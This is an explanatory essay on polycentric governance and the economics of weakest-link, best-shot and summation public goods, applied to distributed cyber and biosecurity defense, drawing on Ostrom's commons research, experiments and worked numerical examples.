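# Polycentric governance and the coordination of distributed defense

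## What polycentric governance is and why it is proposed for defense

In polycentric governance, many formally independent authorities govern overlapping parts of the same problem under some shared rules. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed the idea from the 1960s onward, first for American cities and their police forces, and later for fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Legal scholars have since applied it to cybersecurity.

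People propose polycentric governance for defense because the two obvious alternatives are both unattractive. A society worried about dangerous capabilities, such as software that breaks into networks or methods for making a pathogen, could put a single authority in charge of both those capabilities and the defenses against them. The authority would set rules for everyone, monitor compliance and punish breaches. But it may be slow or badly informed, its officials may abuse their position, and their mistakes would expose everybody at once. Alternatively, each firm, hospital and government could protect itself as best it can. Nobody would then have much reason to pay for protection that mostly helps other people, and one victim's warning may never reach the next. Supporters of polycentric governance want to keep the defenders separate while still having common standards, monitoring, response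 and sanctions.

### Public goods, common-pool resources and free riding

Which arrangement works depends partly on what people are trying to provide or protect. A street lamp is a public good because it is hard to keep its light from passers-by who did not pay for it, and one person's use leaves just as much light for others. A fishing lake open to everyone is a common-pool resource because it is also hard to keep people out, but each fish one angler takes leaves fewer for the rest.

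Both invite free riding, which means enjoying what others provide without contributing. A tenant who uses the dish soap in a shared kitchen but never buys any is a free rider. If enough tenants do the same, there is no soap, even though they would all rather chip in than go without.

### Cities with many governments

*The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) challenged the prevailing view of how American metropolitan regions should be governed. A region typically had no government of its own. Counties, cities, special districts, and state and federal agencies all governed parts of it at once. Reformers saw duplication and "organized chaos", and they wanted to merge these bodies into one large unit, which the paper called Gargantua, a borrowed nickname.

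Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren proposed studying metropolitan areas with many separate governments before condemning the arrangement. They used "polycentric" to mean having many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other. Whether those centers behave as a system was, for them, an empirical question whose answer varies from place to place. It depends on whether the governments take account of one another when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, and can turn to central mechanisms to resolve their conflicts.

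Much of the case for polycentric governance rests on differences in scale. Some public concerns, such as a playground, affect one neighborhood, while others, such as smog, affect a whole basin, so no one size of government suits them all. Pasadena could do little about its severe smog because the polluted air extended far beyond the city. Los Angeles organized pollution control by county instead, and when even the counties proved too small, the state of California took on a growing role. Ostrom and colleagues accepted that large units suit harbors, mass transit and imported water. But they worried that Gargantua, their name for a single metropolitan government, would respond poorly to small groups of residents because of its long chains of command. Residents might wait two or three years for a sidewalk, even when they were paying for it themselves.

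They also distinguished between deciding on a service and producing it. After the city of Lakewood incorporated in 1954, it and other new cities bought services from Los Angeles County. A town could order one police car on continuous patrol, with its support services, at a stated price. It could also do the work itself or, for jobs such as street sweeping, hire a private contractor. The distinction matters for defense because a small organization may know what protection it needs but be unable to produce it.

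Spillovers remain a problem under polycentric governance. A town that enforces pollution rules puts its own firms at a disadvantage against those next door, so each town excuses its inaction by pointing at the others. For such cases, Ostrom and colleagues called for governmental mechanisms that cover everyone affected, with sanctions if necessary. Even the founding example of polycentric government, water supply in southern California, relied on a higher authority. When suppliers pumping from the same underground basins could not agree on their claims, they went to the state courts, whose decisions became much of the region's water policy.

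Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the argument in the 1970s by studying policing in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and elsewhere. They found no large, centralized department that outperformed smaller departments serving similar neighborhoods across their indicators. In a wider study of 80 metropolitan areas, efficiency was higher where many departments ran patrols, and also where only a few organizations ran services such as radio communication and crime laboratories. This is decent evidence against merging everything, but it mostly concerns local crime and may not apply to attackers who can strike targets across the country at once.

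### Hardin's pasture

The Ostroms' later work became famous for answering an objection from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) described a pasture open to all. Each herder gets the whole benefit of adding an animal but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Ten years later, Hardin wrote that the only solutions were private enterprise or socialism, that is, private owners or the state.

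In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom answered both with theory and cases. The theory is a game in which two herders share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. Each can graze half that number or as many as he likes. An external authority may fine a herder 2 units for overgrazing, and may or may not know who did it. The profits are as follows.

| Situation | Both keep to the limit | One overgrazes | Both overgraze |
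|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | 10 each | 11 for him, −1 for the other | 0 each |
| Authority that never errs | 10 each | 9 for him, −1 for the other | −2 each |
| Authority that is right 70% of the time | 9.4 each | 9.6 for him, −1.6 for the other | −1.4 each |

Without an authority, each of two herders earns 1 unit more by overgrazing, whatever the other does (11 instead of 10 if the other holds back, 0 instead of −1 if he overgrazes). Both therefore overgraze and end with nothing. An all-knowing authority could prevent this by fining overgrazers 2 units, but a fallible one also fines some innocent herders, which weakens the deterrent. Suppose it fines an overgrazer with probability *y* and an innocent herder with probability *x*. Overgrazing then raises a herder's expected fine by 2*y* − 2*x*, which must exceed the 1 unit he gains in order to deter him. If the authority is equally accurate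 about both kinds of herder, so that *x* = 1 − *y*, it must be right more than 75% of the time. At 70%, the herders still overgraze and also pay fines, so they end up worse off than with no authority.

The 75% figure depends on the size of the fine. A heavier fine would deter people even if the controller had less accurate information, but it would also punish the wrongly accused more severely. Whatever numbers are chosen, a single controller needs to know what people are doing, and Hardin's followers had mostly assumed that this knowledge took no effort to obtain.

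Private ownership also has problems. Rain may fall on only one half of a divided meadow, and migrating fish cannot be fenced in. Ostrom added another possibility, in which the herders negotiate their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. They know the meadow, see each other daily, and can each veto a bad deal. She acknowledged that herders can misjudge how much grazing the land can support and that their monitoring can break down. But she argued that people sometimes make such arrangements work, which Hardin's reasoning had ruled out.

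### The eight design principles

To find out when they manage it, Ostrom compared shared resources that users had governed successfully for very long periods, among them Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals. The specific rules differed everywhere. She found seven features common to all of them and an eighth in the larger systems, and named them design principles:

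1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules for taking from it fit local conditions, and fit what users must put in as labor, materials or money.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and these monitors answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Rule-breakers face graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that start small and grow with repeated or serious violations.
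6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Governments outside the group do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance is nested: small units sit inside larger ones, and each handles problems of its own scale.

The irrigated land around Valencia, in Spain, shows how these work together. In 1435, 84 farmers from two canals met in a monastery to approve written rules, some of which were already centuries old. The right to water belongs to particular plots of land, so everyone knows who holds it. In years of plenty, farmers take what they need. In the more usual dry season, the farmers on each canal take water in a fixed order, and each may use as much as his crops require, provided he wastes none. In a severe drought, the crops that most need water get it first. The farmers of each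 canal meet every two or three years to elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must himself farm land on that canal.

Monitoring takes the farmers little effort. The farmer next in line waits by the canal and watches the one ahead of him, and both watch the guards, whose wages they pay. Seven syndics sit as a water court outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings and decide cases on the spot, without lawyers. A syndic steps aside when the dispute concerns his own canal. When water runs low, the syndics can then hold a second session to coordinate among the canals, which is an example of nesting. No outside authority has had enough presence to enforce the rules day to day.

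Books of fines survive from Castellón, where farmers ran a similar system. Guards and farmers there brought 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Most fines were a few pennies, although the rules allowed far more, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year had only one offense. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, and roughly 200 thefts were recorded, a rate of 0.8%. The guards surely missed some, but compliance would still be very high with four times as many thefts. She argued that most people will keep a rule as long as they can see that others are keeping it too. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else, while a harsh fine on a neighbor with a dying crop breeds resentment.

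Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and declined to say that any of them was strictly necessary. She had drawn them from cases already known to have lasted, so those cases could not test them. A 2009 review of more than 100 studies by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás provides better evidence. Two-thirds of the studies confirmed that most of the principles were present in robust systems and absent in failures. Nearly all of this evidence concerns neighbors tempted to cheat one another, and whether the principles also hold against outside attackers is a separate question.

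### Decentralized, fragmented, polycentric

In a polycentric system, each unit has authority that no center delegated to it. In a decentralized system, a center has handed down some of its authority and could presumably take it back, as a national agency can close its regional offices. In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) contrasted polycentric systems with monocentric ones, in which one office or decision structure holds the final monopoly on legitimate force and on making, enforcing and changing the law. He expected that a mostly polycentric system could contain monocentric parts, and vice versa.

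A system needs more than many authorities to be polycentric. Ten hospitals that each buy their own security software and never communicate are fragmented. In *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*, a working draft, McGinnis (2015) uses "multiplicity" for the number of independent units. His definition of a polycentric system also requires the units to have overlapping responsibilities and to share a stock of laws, norms or common understandings. Vincent Ostrom put more weight on mutual adjustment, meaning each unit changes what it does in response to the others, within general rules. He took that emphasis on rules from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected it. The ten hospitals would start to qualify if they agreed on a common rule for reporting break-ins, changed their own defenses in response to reports, and had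 somewhere to take a complaint about a member that failed to report.

A polycentric system can still work badly. Vincent Ostrom listed three conditions for an efficient one: the units must match the scale of the effects they deal with, they must cooperate where joint work benefits them all, and there must be some further arrangement for resolving conflicts among them. The first condition is hard to meet in defense, because a flaw in a popular program affects users in nearly every country and no government has jurisdiction over all of them.

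### Distributed defense and what AI changes

Distributed defense is protection supplied by many separate actors, each guarding its own part. For example, a company protects its network, a laboratory protects its samples, and a volunteer protects the free software he or she maintains. A well-known argument for it comes from Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, whose essay "My techno-optimism" Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his position defensive accelerationism, or "d/acc", though the "d" can also stand for "decentralized" or "differential". He argues that people should speed up protective technologies without concentrating power, and the crypto news outlet Unchained quoted his objection to plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". AI makes the question of how to organize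 defense more pressing because it makes attacks cheaper and faster and lets people without much skill carry them out.

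## Which defense tasks independent actors can supply

Whether separate actors can protect one another depends on how their efforts combine. Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that any one person provides, while under the best-shot rule everyone gets the largest.

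Jack Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link problem, retold by Riedl, Rohde and Strobel in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2011), is Anarchia, a flat island with no government. Each citizen builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. If the sea gets over one dike it floods the whole island, so the lowest dike sets everyone's protection. An asteroid heading for Earth is a best-shot problem, because one successful mission to deflect it protects every country. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary in Resources, argues that a single country would have reason enough to pay for that mission alone. Greenhouse gas emissions are a summation problem, because only the total across all countries matters.

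### What each defender chooses

The economist Hal Varian applied these rules to computer security. In the model from Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), actor *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ, which costs him *c*ᵢ per unit. Everyone's efforts together produce an amount of protection *F*, and the system survives with probability *P*(*F*). More protection always helps, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The actor gains *v*ᵢ if the system survives, so he picks *x*ᵢ to maximize

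*P*(*F*(*x*))*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *F*(*x*) is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of all the efforts.

When *F* is the sum of everyone's effort, each actor keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost them more than it benefits them. This happens where *v*ᵢ*P*′(*F*) = *c*ᵢ, with *P*′ being the rise in the chance of survival from one more unit. The actor with the highest ratio of value to cost stops last. Everyone else already has more protection than they would have supplied themselves, so they add nothing. The one actor who does all the work stops too early, because they count only their own benefit. The group would do best if effort continued until *P*′(*F*) times the sum of everyone's values fell to the cost of the lowest-cost supplier. The actor who does the work may not be that supplier, since someone who values protection less may be able to produce it at lower cost. *A Tale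 of Two Mechanisms* (2015) describes a similar result for networks where one user's effort protects only some of the others. There is always an equilibrium (a set of choices where nobody gains by changing only their own) in which each user either makes a full effort or free rides.

If protection depends only on the largest single effort, any smaller effort is wasted. Again one actor supplies everything and stops too early. Varian expects it to be the one with the highest ratio of value to cost, but if two actors are nearly alike, either could end up with the job. Each would prefer that the other did it, so both may wait. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, similarly worried that governments would rather leave the bill for asteroid defense to another country that can afford it.

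When defense depends on the minimum effort, nobody gains by doing more than the least active defender, so each actor matches the others until more effort is no longer worth its cost to him. The actor with the lowest ratio of value to cost therefore sets the ceiling. But any common level of effort between zero and that ceiling is an equilibrium, because an actor who expects his neighbors to build low dikes would waste money on a high one.

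To illustrate the size of these gaps, suppose 20 firms each value survival at 10 and pay 1 per unit of effort. Let *P*(*F*) = 1 − *e*^(−*F*) be the chance of survival with *F* units of protection, so 2.3 units give a 90% chance.

| How efforts combine | Who makes an effort | Survival if each firm decides alone | Survival at the best level for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | One firm, or several sharing 2.3 units | 90% | 99.5% |
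| Maximum | One firm, 2.3 units | 90% | 99.5% |
| Minimum, identical firms | All, up to 2.3 units each | Up to 90% | 90% |
| Minimum, one firm values survival at only 2 | All, up to 0.7 units each | Up to 50% | 90% |

When defense depends on the sum of the firms' efforts or on the largest single effort, the firms accept a 10% chance of failure, though 0.5% would be best for them jointly. The gap grows with the number of firms, because the total benefit rises while the volunteer's own benefit stays the same. When defense depends on the weakest link, identical firms have no such gap, as long as they trust each other enough to reach the best equilibrium. Each firm must pay for its own dike, so the total cost grows with the group along with the total benefit.

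But real defenders are rarely identical. Suppose the firm that values survival at 2 is a small clinic whose network connects to the others. It stops at 0.7 units of effort, which lowers everyone's chance of survival to 50%. The clinic is acting sensibly, because raising its effort to the best level would cost it about 1.6 and bring it only 0.8. If it did so anyway, the other 19 firms would each gain about 2.4 after paying for their own extra effort, so they could cover the clinic's loss for about 0.04 each.

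### Twenty defenders, twenty searchers

The more laboratories hold a dangerous sample, the less likely it is that all of them keep it secure. Suppose each laboratory has a 0.99 probability of keeping its sample secure for a year, and failures are independent. The probability that all succeed is 0.95 for five laboratories, 0.82 (0.99²⁰) for 20, and 0.37 for 100. For 100 laboratories to reach 0.82, each would need a probability of 0.998.

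Adding people to a search makes it more likely to succeed. If each of 20 searchers independently has a 10% chance of finding a software flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 88%. Strictly speaking, the result depends on everyone's effort, like a sum, rather than only on the best searcher's, like a maximum, because even a weak searcher improves the group's chances. The same arithmetic applies to attackers, so 20 of them with the same individual odds also have an 88% chance of finding the flaw.

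These calculations treat breaches as chance events, but an attacker chooses his target. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyze a game in which a defender with budget *X* must hold *n* entry points and an attacker with budget *Y* needs only one. Whoever puts more into a point wins it, with ties going to the defender. The attacker does best by putting everything into one randomly chosen point, and the defender by covering all points equally. If *X* is at least *nY*, the defender survives with probability 1 − *nY*/(2*X*). With ten entry points, the defender needs ten times the attacker's budget for even odds and 50 times for a 90% chance. This defender is already a single planner with a single budget, so central control wouldn't remove the need to outspend the attacker so heavily.

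Varian also added an attacker to his model, with survival depending on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender has the lower cost relative to what she has at stake, the attacker gives up and she does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker has the lower cost relative to his stake, she has to defend as hard as she can, and he still attacks. A fall in the cost of attacks can therefore shift a contest from the first outcome to the second, even if defense gets no more expensive.

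### When failures coincide

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails when searchers share software. If all 20 searchers use the same AI model, and it can recognize only 10% of flaws, each searcher still has a 10% chance of finding a given flaw. But they all miss the same flaws, so the group's chance is also 10% instead of 88%. Using two models whose misses are unrelated would raise it to 19%, and using five would raise it to 41%. The number of different methods can therefore matter much more than the number of people searching.

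For the 20 laboratories the effect is more mixed. Suppose they all run the same access software, and in one year out of 100 somebody exploits a flaw in it everywhere. The probability that all 20 hold rises from 0.82 to 0.99, but in the bad year they all fail together, which would almost never happen if they were independent. The average number of failures is still 0.2 a year. This is a good trade if a single escaped pathogen does nearly all the harm, but a bad one for hospitals, because 20 hospitals that fail together can't take each other's patients.

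Shared blind spots also weaken backup checks. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. It is uncertain how far AI models share blind spots in security work. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites research on negotiation in which AI agents with similar training converged on correlated strategies. This makes shared blind spots plausible, though negotiating is a different task from looking for flaws.

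People can undermine a backup even when it shares no software with the main system. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable because the people responsible free ride on each other. For example, one careful reviewer might catch 90% of errors, while two who each relax to 60%, trusting the other to notice, would catch only 84% between them.

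### Sorting the real tasks

Finding a flaw is a best-shot task, since the defenders need to find it only once. Whether anyone will pay for the search depends on how much each party has at stake. *Critical Factors for Providing Transnational Public Goods* (Barrett, 2006) gives a simple test for goods that are either supplied or not. If one party would gain more than the whole cost, the good will probably be supplied, and that party may well pay for it alone. If only the combined benefits exceed the cost, the beneficiaries have to share it. For polio vaccines, the benefit to a single country exceeded the cost. An American charity funded the research for American patients, and the rest of the world got the vaccines too. Vaccines for tropical diseases fail the test because the countries that need them are poor. By the same reasoning, flaws in a rich company's main product will attract searchers,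 but flaws in a free component used by thousands of small organizations may attract none.

Patching involves two tasks, writing the fix and installing it. Writing it is a best-shot task, and the vendor usually has both the motive and the source code. Installing it is closer to a weakest-link task, at least among connected networks, because, as Riedl and colleagues note, hackers usually get in through a weakly protected machine and use it as a stepping stone. This is less true when the owners have divided the network well, since an unpatched machine then mostly harms its own user.

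Economists call the cases in between "weaker-link" goods. Low contributions do the most damage, but higher ones still help. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) shows that such games have only one equilibrium, so defenders no longer risk settling at a worse one, though that equilibrium may not be a good outcome. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that suitable institutions can leave everyone better off than any equilibrium does.

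Warning resembles a best-shot task in that one alarm is enough, but often only one actor has seen the attack, and nobody else can raise the alarm if he keeps quiet. Barrett describes how China kept secret the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. Other countries could not prepare, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. China had broken no legal duty, because international rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A warning also has to reach people who can act on it, and here the least attentive recipient matters again.

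Containing a dangerous capability is the clearest weakest-link task. One laboratory that loses a pathogen, one DNA supplier that doesn't check its orders or one developer that publishes a dangerous AI model can undo everyone else's precautions. Barrett puts defense against bioterrorism in this group. Each country gets only a fraction of the benefit from its own precautions and can't count on other countries to take theirs, so he expects countries to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, such as by stockpiling vaccines. This is also the task where having many independent actors is plainly a disadvantage. Cutting the number of holders from 100 to five reduces the chance of a release more than most improvements to their security could.

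### What a coordinator has to add

One actor with enough at stake may carry out a best-shot task without a coordinator. If no actor has enough at stake, someone has to collect money from the beneficiaries, and when several actors could do the job, someone should settle who will. Experiments support the theoretical prediction that people free ride most under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern when players contributed one after another.

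A weakest-link task mainly requires a minimum standard. Varian shows why such a standard works when combined with liability, so that anyone who falls below it must pay the others' losses if the system fails, and anyone who meets it owes nothing. If the others comply, each actor complies too, because doing less would save a little effort but risk a large bill. No one does more than the standard requires, since the extra effort would be wasted. The standard also lets actors know what to expect from each other, which matters when there are many possible equilibria.

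Knowing exactly what the standard is helps people a great deal. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, put students in groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. In the weakest-link version, every member lost €15 unless all ten contributed at least a required number of tokens. Some groups knew the number was 15, while others knew only that it lay between 10 and 20. When members could first make nonbinding announcements of what they intended to give, 90% of the groups with a known requirement succeeded, while the average chance of success with an uncertain one was 15%. Without the announcements, the figures were 30% and 2%.

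The average contribution barely changed under uncertainty, but a few people gave little or nothing, and the others could not make up for them. When contributions added up, uncertainty mattered much less (60% against 50%, with announcements), although Barrett and Dannenberg had found a drop from 80% to 7% in earlier experiments. Each condition had only eight to ten groups, but the weakest-link effect is large. It suggests that a rule such as "install critical fixes within seven days" will protect a network better than "take reasonable precautions", even if seven days isn't quite the right number.

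Defenders must also be able to check whether others meet the standard. Barrett's example is oil tankers, which used to flush oily ballast water into the sea. International negotiations from the 1920s onward focused on limiting how much tankers could release in particular zones, but these limits proved impossible to enforce. In the 1970s a new convention, MARPOL, required separate ballast tanks instead. A port can easily see whether a tanker has them and turn it away if it doesn't. By 2003 countries with almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage had joined, and Barrett describes compliance as perfect.

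Group members can effectively exclude uncooperative partners without a central authority. Riedl and colleagues had groups of eight play a weakest-link game for 30 rounds, with each player choosing an effort from 1 to 7 each round. If all chose 7, each earned 130 points. If all chose 1, each earned 70, and a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only 10. In ordinary groups, effort started high and then fell, averaging 4.0 over the game. In other groups, players could see everyone's past choices and refuse to interact with particular members. Effort in these groups averaged 6.85, and in nine of the ten, everyone was choosing 7 within ten rounds. Players often cut off whoever made the least effort among those they interacted with, and most of the excluded players then increased their effort. Groups of 24 also reached full effort this way.

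This is encouraging for polycentric defense, but about half the time exclusion cost the excluding player money in the short run. It also requires that defenders can see each other's effort and cut the connection, so a hospital could use it against a careless supplier but not against an epidemic. AI agents that defend systems in teams may run into the same problems. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a ten-player weakest-link game for AI agents, and reports that the agents' cooperative tendencies predict how well they perform as teams on scientific work.

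Some weak defenders want to meet the standard but can't afford to, so threatening them achieves little. Smallpox could be eradicated only if every country eliminated it, and some poor countries lacked the means. Outside aid of about $100 million over ten years helped secure benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year, yet rich countries were still reluctant to pay. About a third of the aid came from contributions that the World Health Assembly had made compulsory. Voluntary money came in slowly, even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. A coordinator that can require contributions therefore has an advantage over one that can only request them.

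Funding also helps only if somebody can receive it. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could help isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. That government fell in 1991, and according to the commentary in Resources, the world probably could not eradicate smallpox under such conditions.

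## Whether the commons principles hold against outside attackers

Elinor Ostrom's design principles describe how people who share a resource restrain one another. A farmer in Valencia who takes water out of turn belongs to the group. His neighbors know him, he will need water again soon, and he had a vote on the officer who helps judge him. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's network is an outsider whom the staff don't know, and he may live in a country whose police will leave him alone. He also adapts to the hospital's defenses, and can break in on a Saturday if the hospital reviews its login records only on weekdays.

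Defenders facing an outside attacker still have to keep each other from shirking, since each would rather leave the work to others. A commons principle may therefore help them cooperate even if it is useless against the attacker.

### How well the principles predict success in their own field

The best evidence on the principles is the final version of the review mentioned earlier, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), which scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, a little below the score for moderate support. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so a lot of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

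They also examined 77 individual cases, recording whether users had managed the resource successfully over the long term and which principles were present. They split three of the principles in two, making 11. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the number of cases varies by principle. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Principle | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it | Cases |
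|---|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 79% | 8% | 63 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 71% | 36% | 42 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 80% | 0% | 30 |
| Benefits match contributions | 92% | 10% | 22 |
| Users help change the rules | 74% | 27% | 49 |
| Monitors are present | 76% | 14% | 63 |
| Monitors answer to the users | 96% | 20% | 38 |
| Graduated sanctions | 65% | 25% | 36 |
| Cheap, quick dispute resolution | 76% | 25% | 42 |
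| Government respects the right to organize | 68% | 30% | 51 |
| Nesting | 68% | 36% | 51 |

These differences are large, and all but the one for nesting are statistically significant at the 5% level. But they don't prove that the principles cause success. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests where those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards after a forest had already deteriorated. Cox and colleagues also had to rely on what the original researchers chose to report, and were unsure whether the principles apply at larger scales.

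Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, asked which combinations of principles lead to success. They recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries) using a stricter definition of success, which excluded cases where the group was troubled by conflict or distrust, or where the resource was in decline. The 39 cases that met this definition had an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles, compared with 4.3 for the failures. For each type of resource, at most 30% of cases with fewer than six principles succeeded, compared with at least 83% of those with more than nine.

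No single principle was enough for success. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits that match contributions mattered for all three kinds of resource, and graduated sanctions were next in importance. However, only 27 cases had complete information, and the combinations linked to success changed when the researchers made different assumptions about the missing data.

Baggio and colleagues also found that clear membership mattered most for highly mobile resources such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for forests and canals. A farmer can look upstream to see who has taken his water, but a fisherman can't watch the open sea. Attackers are even harder to watch than tuna, which might suggest that defenders should rely heavily on knowing who their partners are. The analogy is limited, though, because attackers, unlike tuna, can pose as members.

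### The principles among defenders

Suppose 20 hospitals agree to warn each other about break-ins and to lend each other specialists after an attack. The warnings are a public good for the group, because one hospital can use a warning without making it less useful to the rest. The specialists' time is a common-pool resource, because a team rebuilding one hospital's servers can't help another, so Ostrom's principles fit it more directly than they fit the warnings.

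Clear boundaries still matter, partly for a new reason. A warning about an unrepaired weakness is also useful to an attacker, so the hospitals need to know who belongs. One study that Cox and colleagues quote found that keeping outsiders off the fishing grounds was villagers' main way of controlling fishing. Villagers can see a strange boat, but a hospital may not notice a thief who logs in with a nurse's password, so it can't take the exclusion of outsiders for granted.

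Rules that fit local conditions are harder to maintain in defense. Valencia's rules for dry years could stay useful for centuries because each drought resembled the last, but attackers change their methods once a rule stops them, so the hospitals would have to keep revising their rules. Tailoring rules to each hospital also has a drawback, since the experiments by Carlsson, Ek and Lange suggest that weakest-link groups need one clear requirement. A sensible compromise would be a common minimum that each hospital meets in its own way.

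Under the same principle, members should benefit in proportion to what they contribute. Hospitals could share the specialists' time this way, with those that often lend staff getting help sooner. The rule works badly when a poor hospital endangers all the others, because that hospital may need far more help than it can give.

The principle that people affected by rules should help make them also works well for defense against attackers. Nurses and technicians know which precautions would delay surgery, and people who helped write a rule have less reason to work around it. But consulting them takes time, and the hospitals may have only hours to respond to an attack. They could decide in advance who may order a disconnection in an emergency, much as Valencia's farmers had rules for severe drought before one came.

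Cox and colleagues proposed separating the monitoring of users from the monitoring of the resource. The hospitals would likewise have two quite different jobs, checking each other's precautions and looking for intruders. Checking on members takes more effort than it did in Valencia, because somebody has to test the backups and review the list of old accounts. In Valencia, the next farmer in line was already standing by the canal. It is probably even more important here that monitors answer to the members, since an inspector learns where every hospital is weak. Looking for intruders is a bit like checking a fish stock, but intruders can delete the records of what they did.

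Graduated sanctions make little sense against attackers. A small fine works on a farmer because the guards have caught him, he will be back, and he cares what his neighbors think. An extortionist abroad may be unidentified and indifferent to the group, and he would learn from a mild response only what he can get away with. Disrupting him requires other powers, such as the power to seize his servers. The hospitals could still use graduated sanctions on a careless member, starting with a reminder, then a fine, then a suspension. But suspension is awkward even then, because a hospital that no longer receives warnings is easier to break into, and an attacker may reach the others through it.

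Cheap, local dispute resolution would help hospitals that disagree about who leaked a warning or whose turn it is to have the specialists, but it doesn't help against attackers. A hospital can negotiate a ransom, but no court will make the extortionist honor the agreement.

The right to organize also remains useful, within limits. A government can let hospitals write their own security rules, but it has good reason to stop them from breaking into a suspected attacker's computers, since they might have the wrong person. Ostrom worried that governments might override local rules, but defenders may also be attacked by a foreign government.

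Nesting is probably more important in defense than it was for canals, because one attacker can hit hospitals in several countries while each hospital sees only its own case. But the evidence from commons such as fisheries and forests is weaker for nesting than for the other principles, so the case for nesting in defense depends more on how far attacks reach than on that evidence.

If Baggio and colleagues are right that the principles work in combination, defenders can't assume that following most of them will bring most of the benefit. The hospitals could follow nearly all of them in dealing with each other and still have no way to restrain the attacker.

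### Small police forces and shared laboratories

The Ostroms' police research is closer to defense than their work on irrigation, because burglars hide and adapt. Reason's *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution* describes the first of these police studies, which Elinor Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker published in 1973. Indianapolis and the surrounding Marion County had merged into a single government called Unigov, but some of the county's towns still ran their own police. The researchers matched three of these towns with three parts of Indianapolis of similar size and with similar residents. They used the standard measures of police performance and also surveyed residents about their experiences with the police. The small forces did better on most measures and about as well on the others.

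This was a good design for its time because it compared similar places under different kinds of police force, but six places are a small sample, and the towns that kept their own police may have differed from the neighborhoods in other ways. Residents can judge whether an officer came promptly and treated them well, but they are less able to judge how well the police deal with a criminal network that operates across the region.

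The later study of 80 metropolitan areas found that crime laboratories work better at a larger scale, but Ostrom explained in a talk to students that this did not require police forces to merge (Common Dreams, 2011). Peter Levine notes in a discussion of her work that a town could pay to use another city's forensic laboratory.

The likely reason is that a small town needs a laboratory too rarely to keep one busy, while patrol officers benefit from knowing the streets. Similarly, in cyber defense, a hospital's own staff are best placed to notice something odd on their network, but a few specialist laboratories could analyze malicious software for everyone.

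Later experience with local policing was less encouraging. In *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016), Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili acknowledge that community policing has been generally ineffective since departments adopted it widely. They blame how federal, state and local agencies interact, rather than local control itself. They may well be right, but this is still a problem for polycentric defense, which also depends on small units working with more powerful ones.

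### Roving bandits

In the fisheries literature, the closest equivalent to outside attackers is "roving bandits", the economist Mancur Olson's term for robbers who take what they can and move on. A bandit who settles down has a reason to keep his victims productive, so that he can tax them next year. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) applied the idea to fishing. The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* uses the label for both long-distance harvesters and market forces that exploit a fishery without any local connection to it. *Roving banditry*, an entry in SESMAD, a database of research on shared resources, explains that such users never experience the results of depleting one place because they can always go elsewhere.

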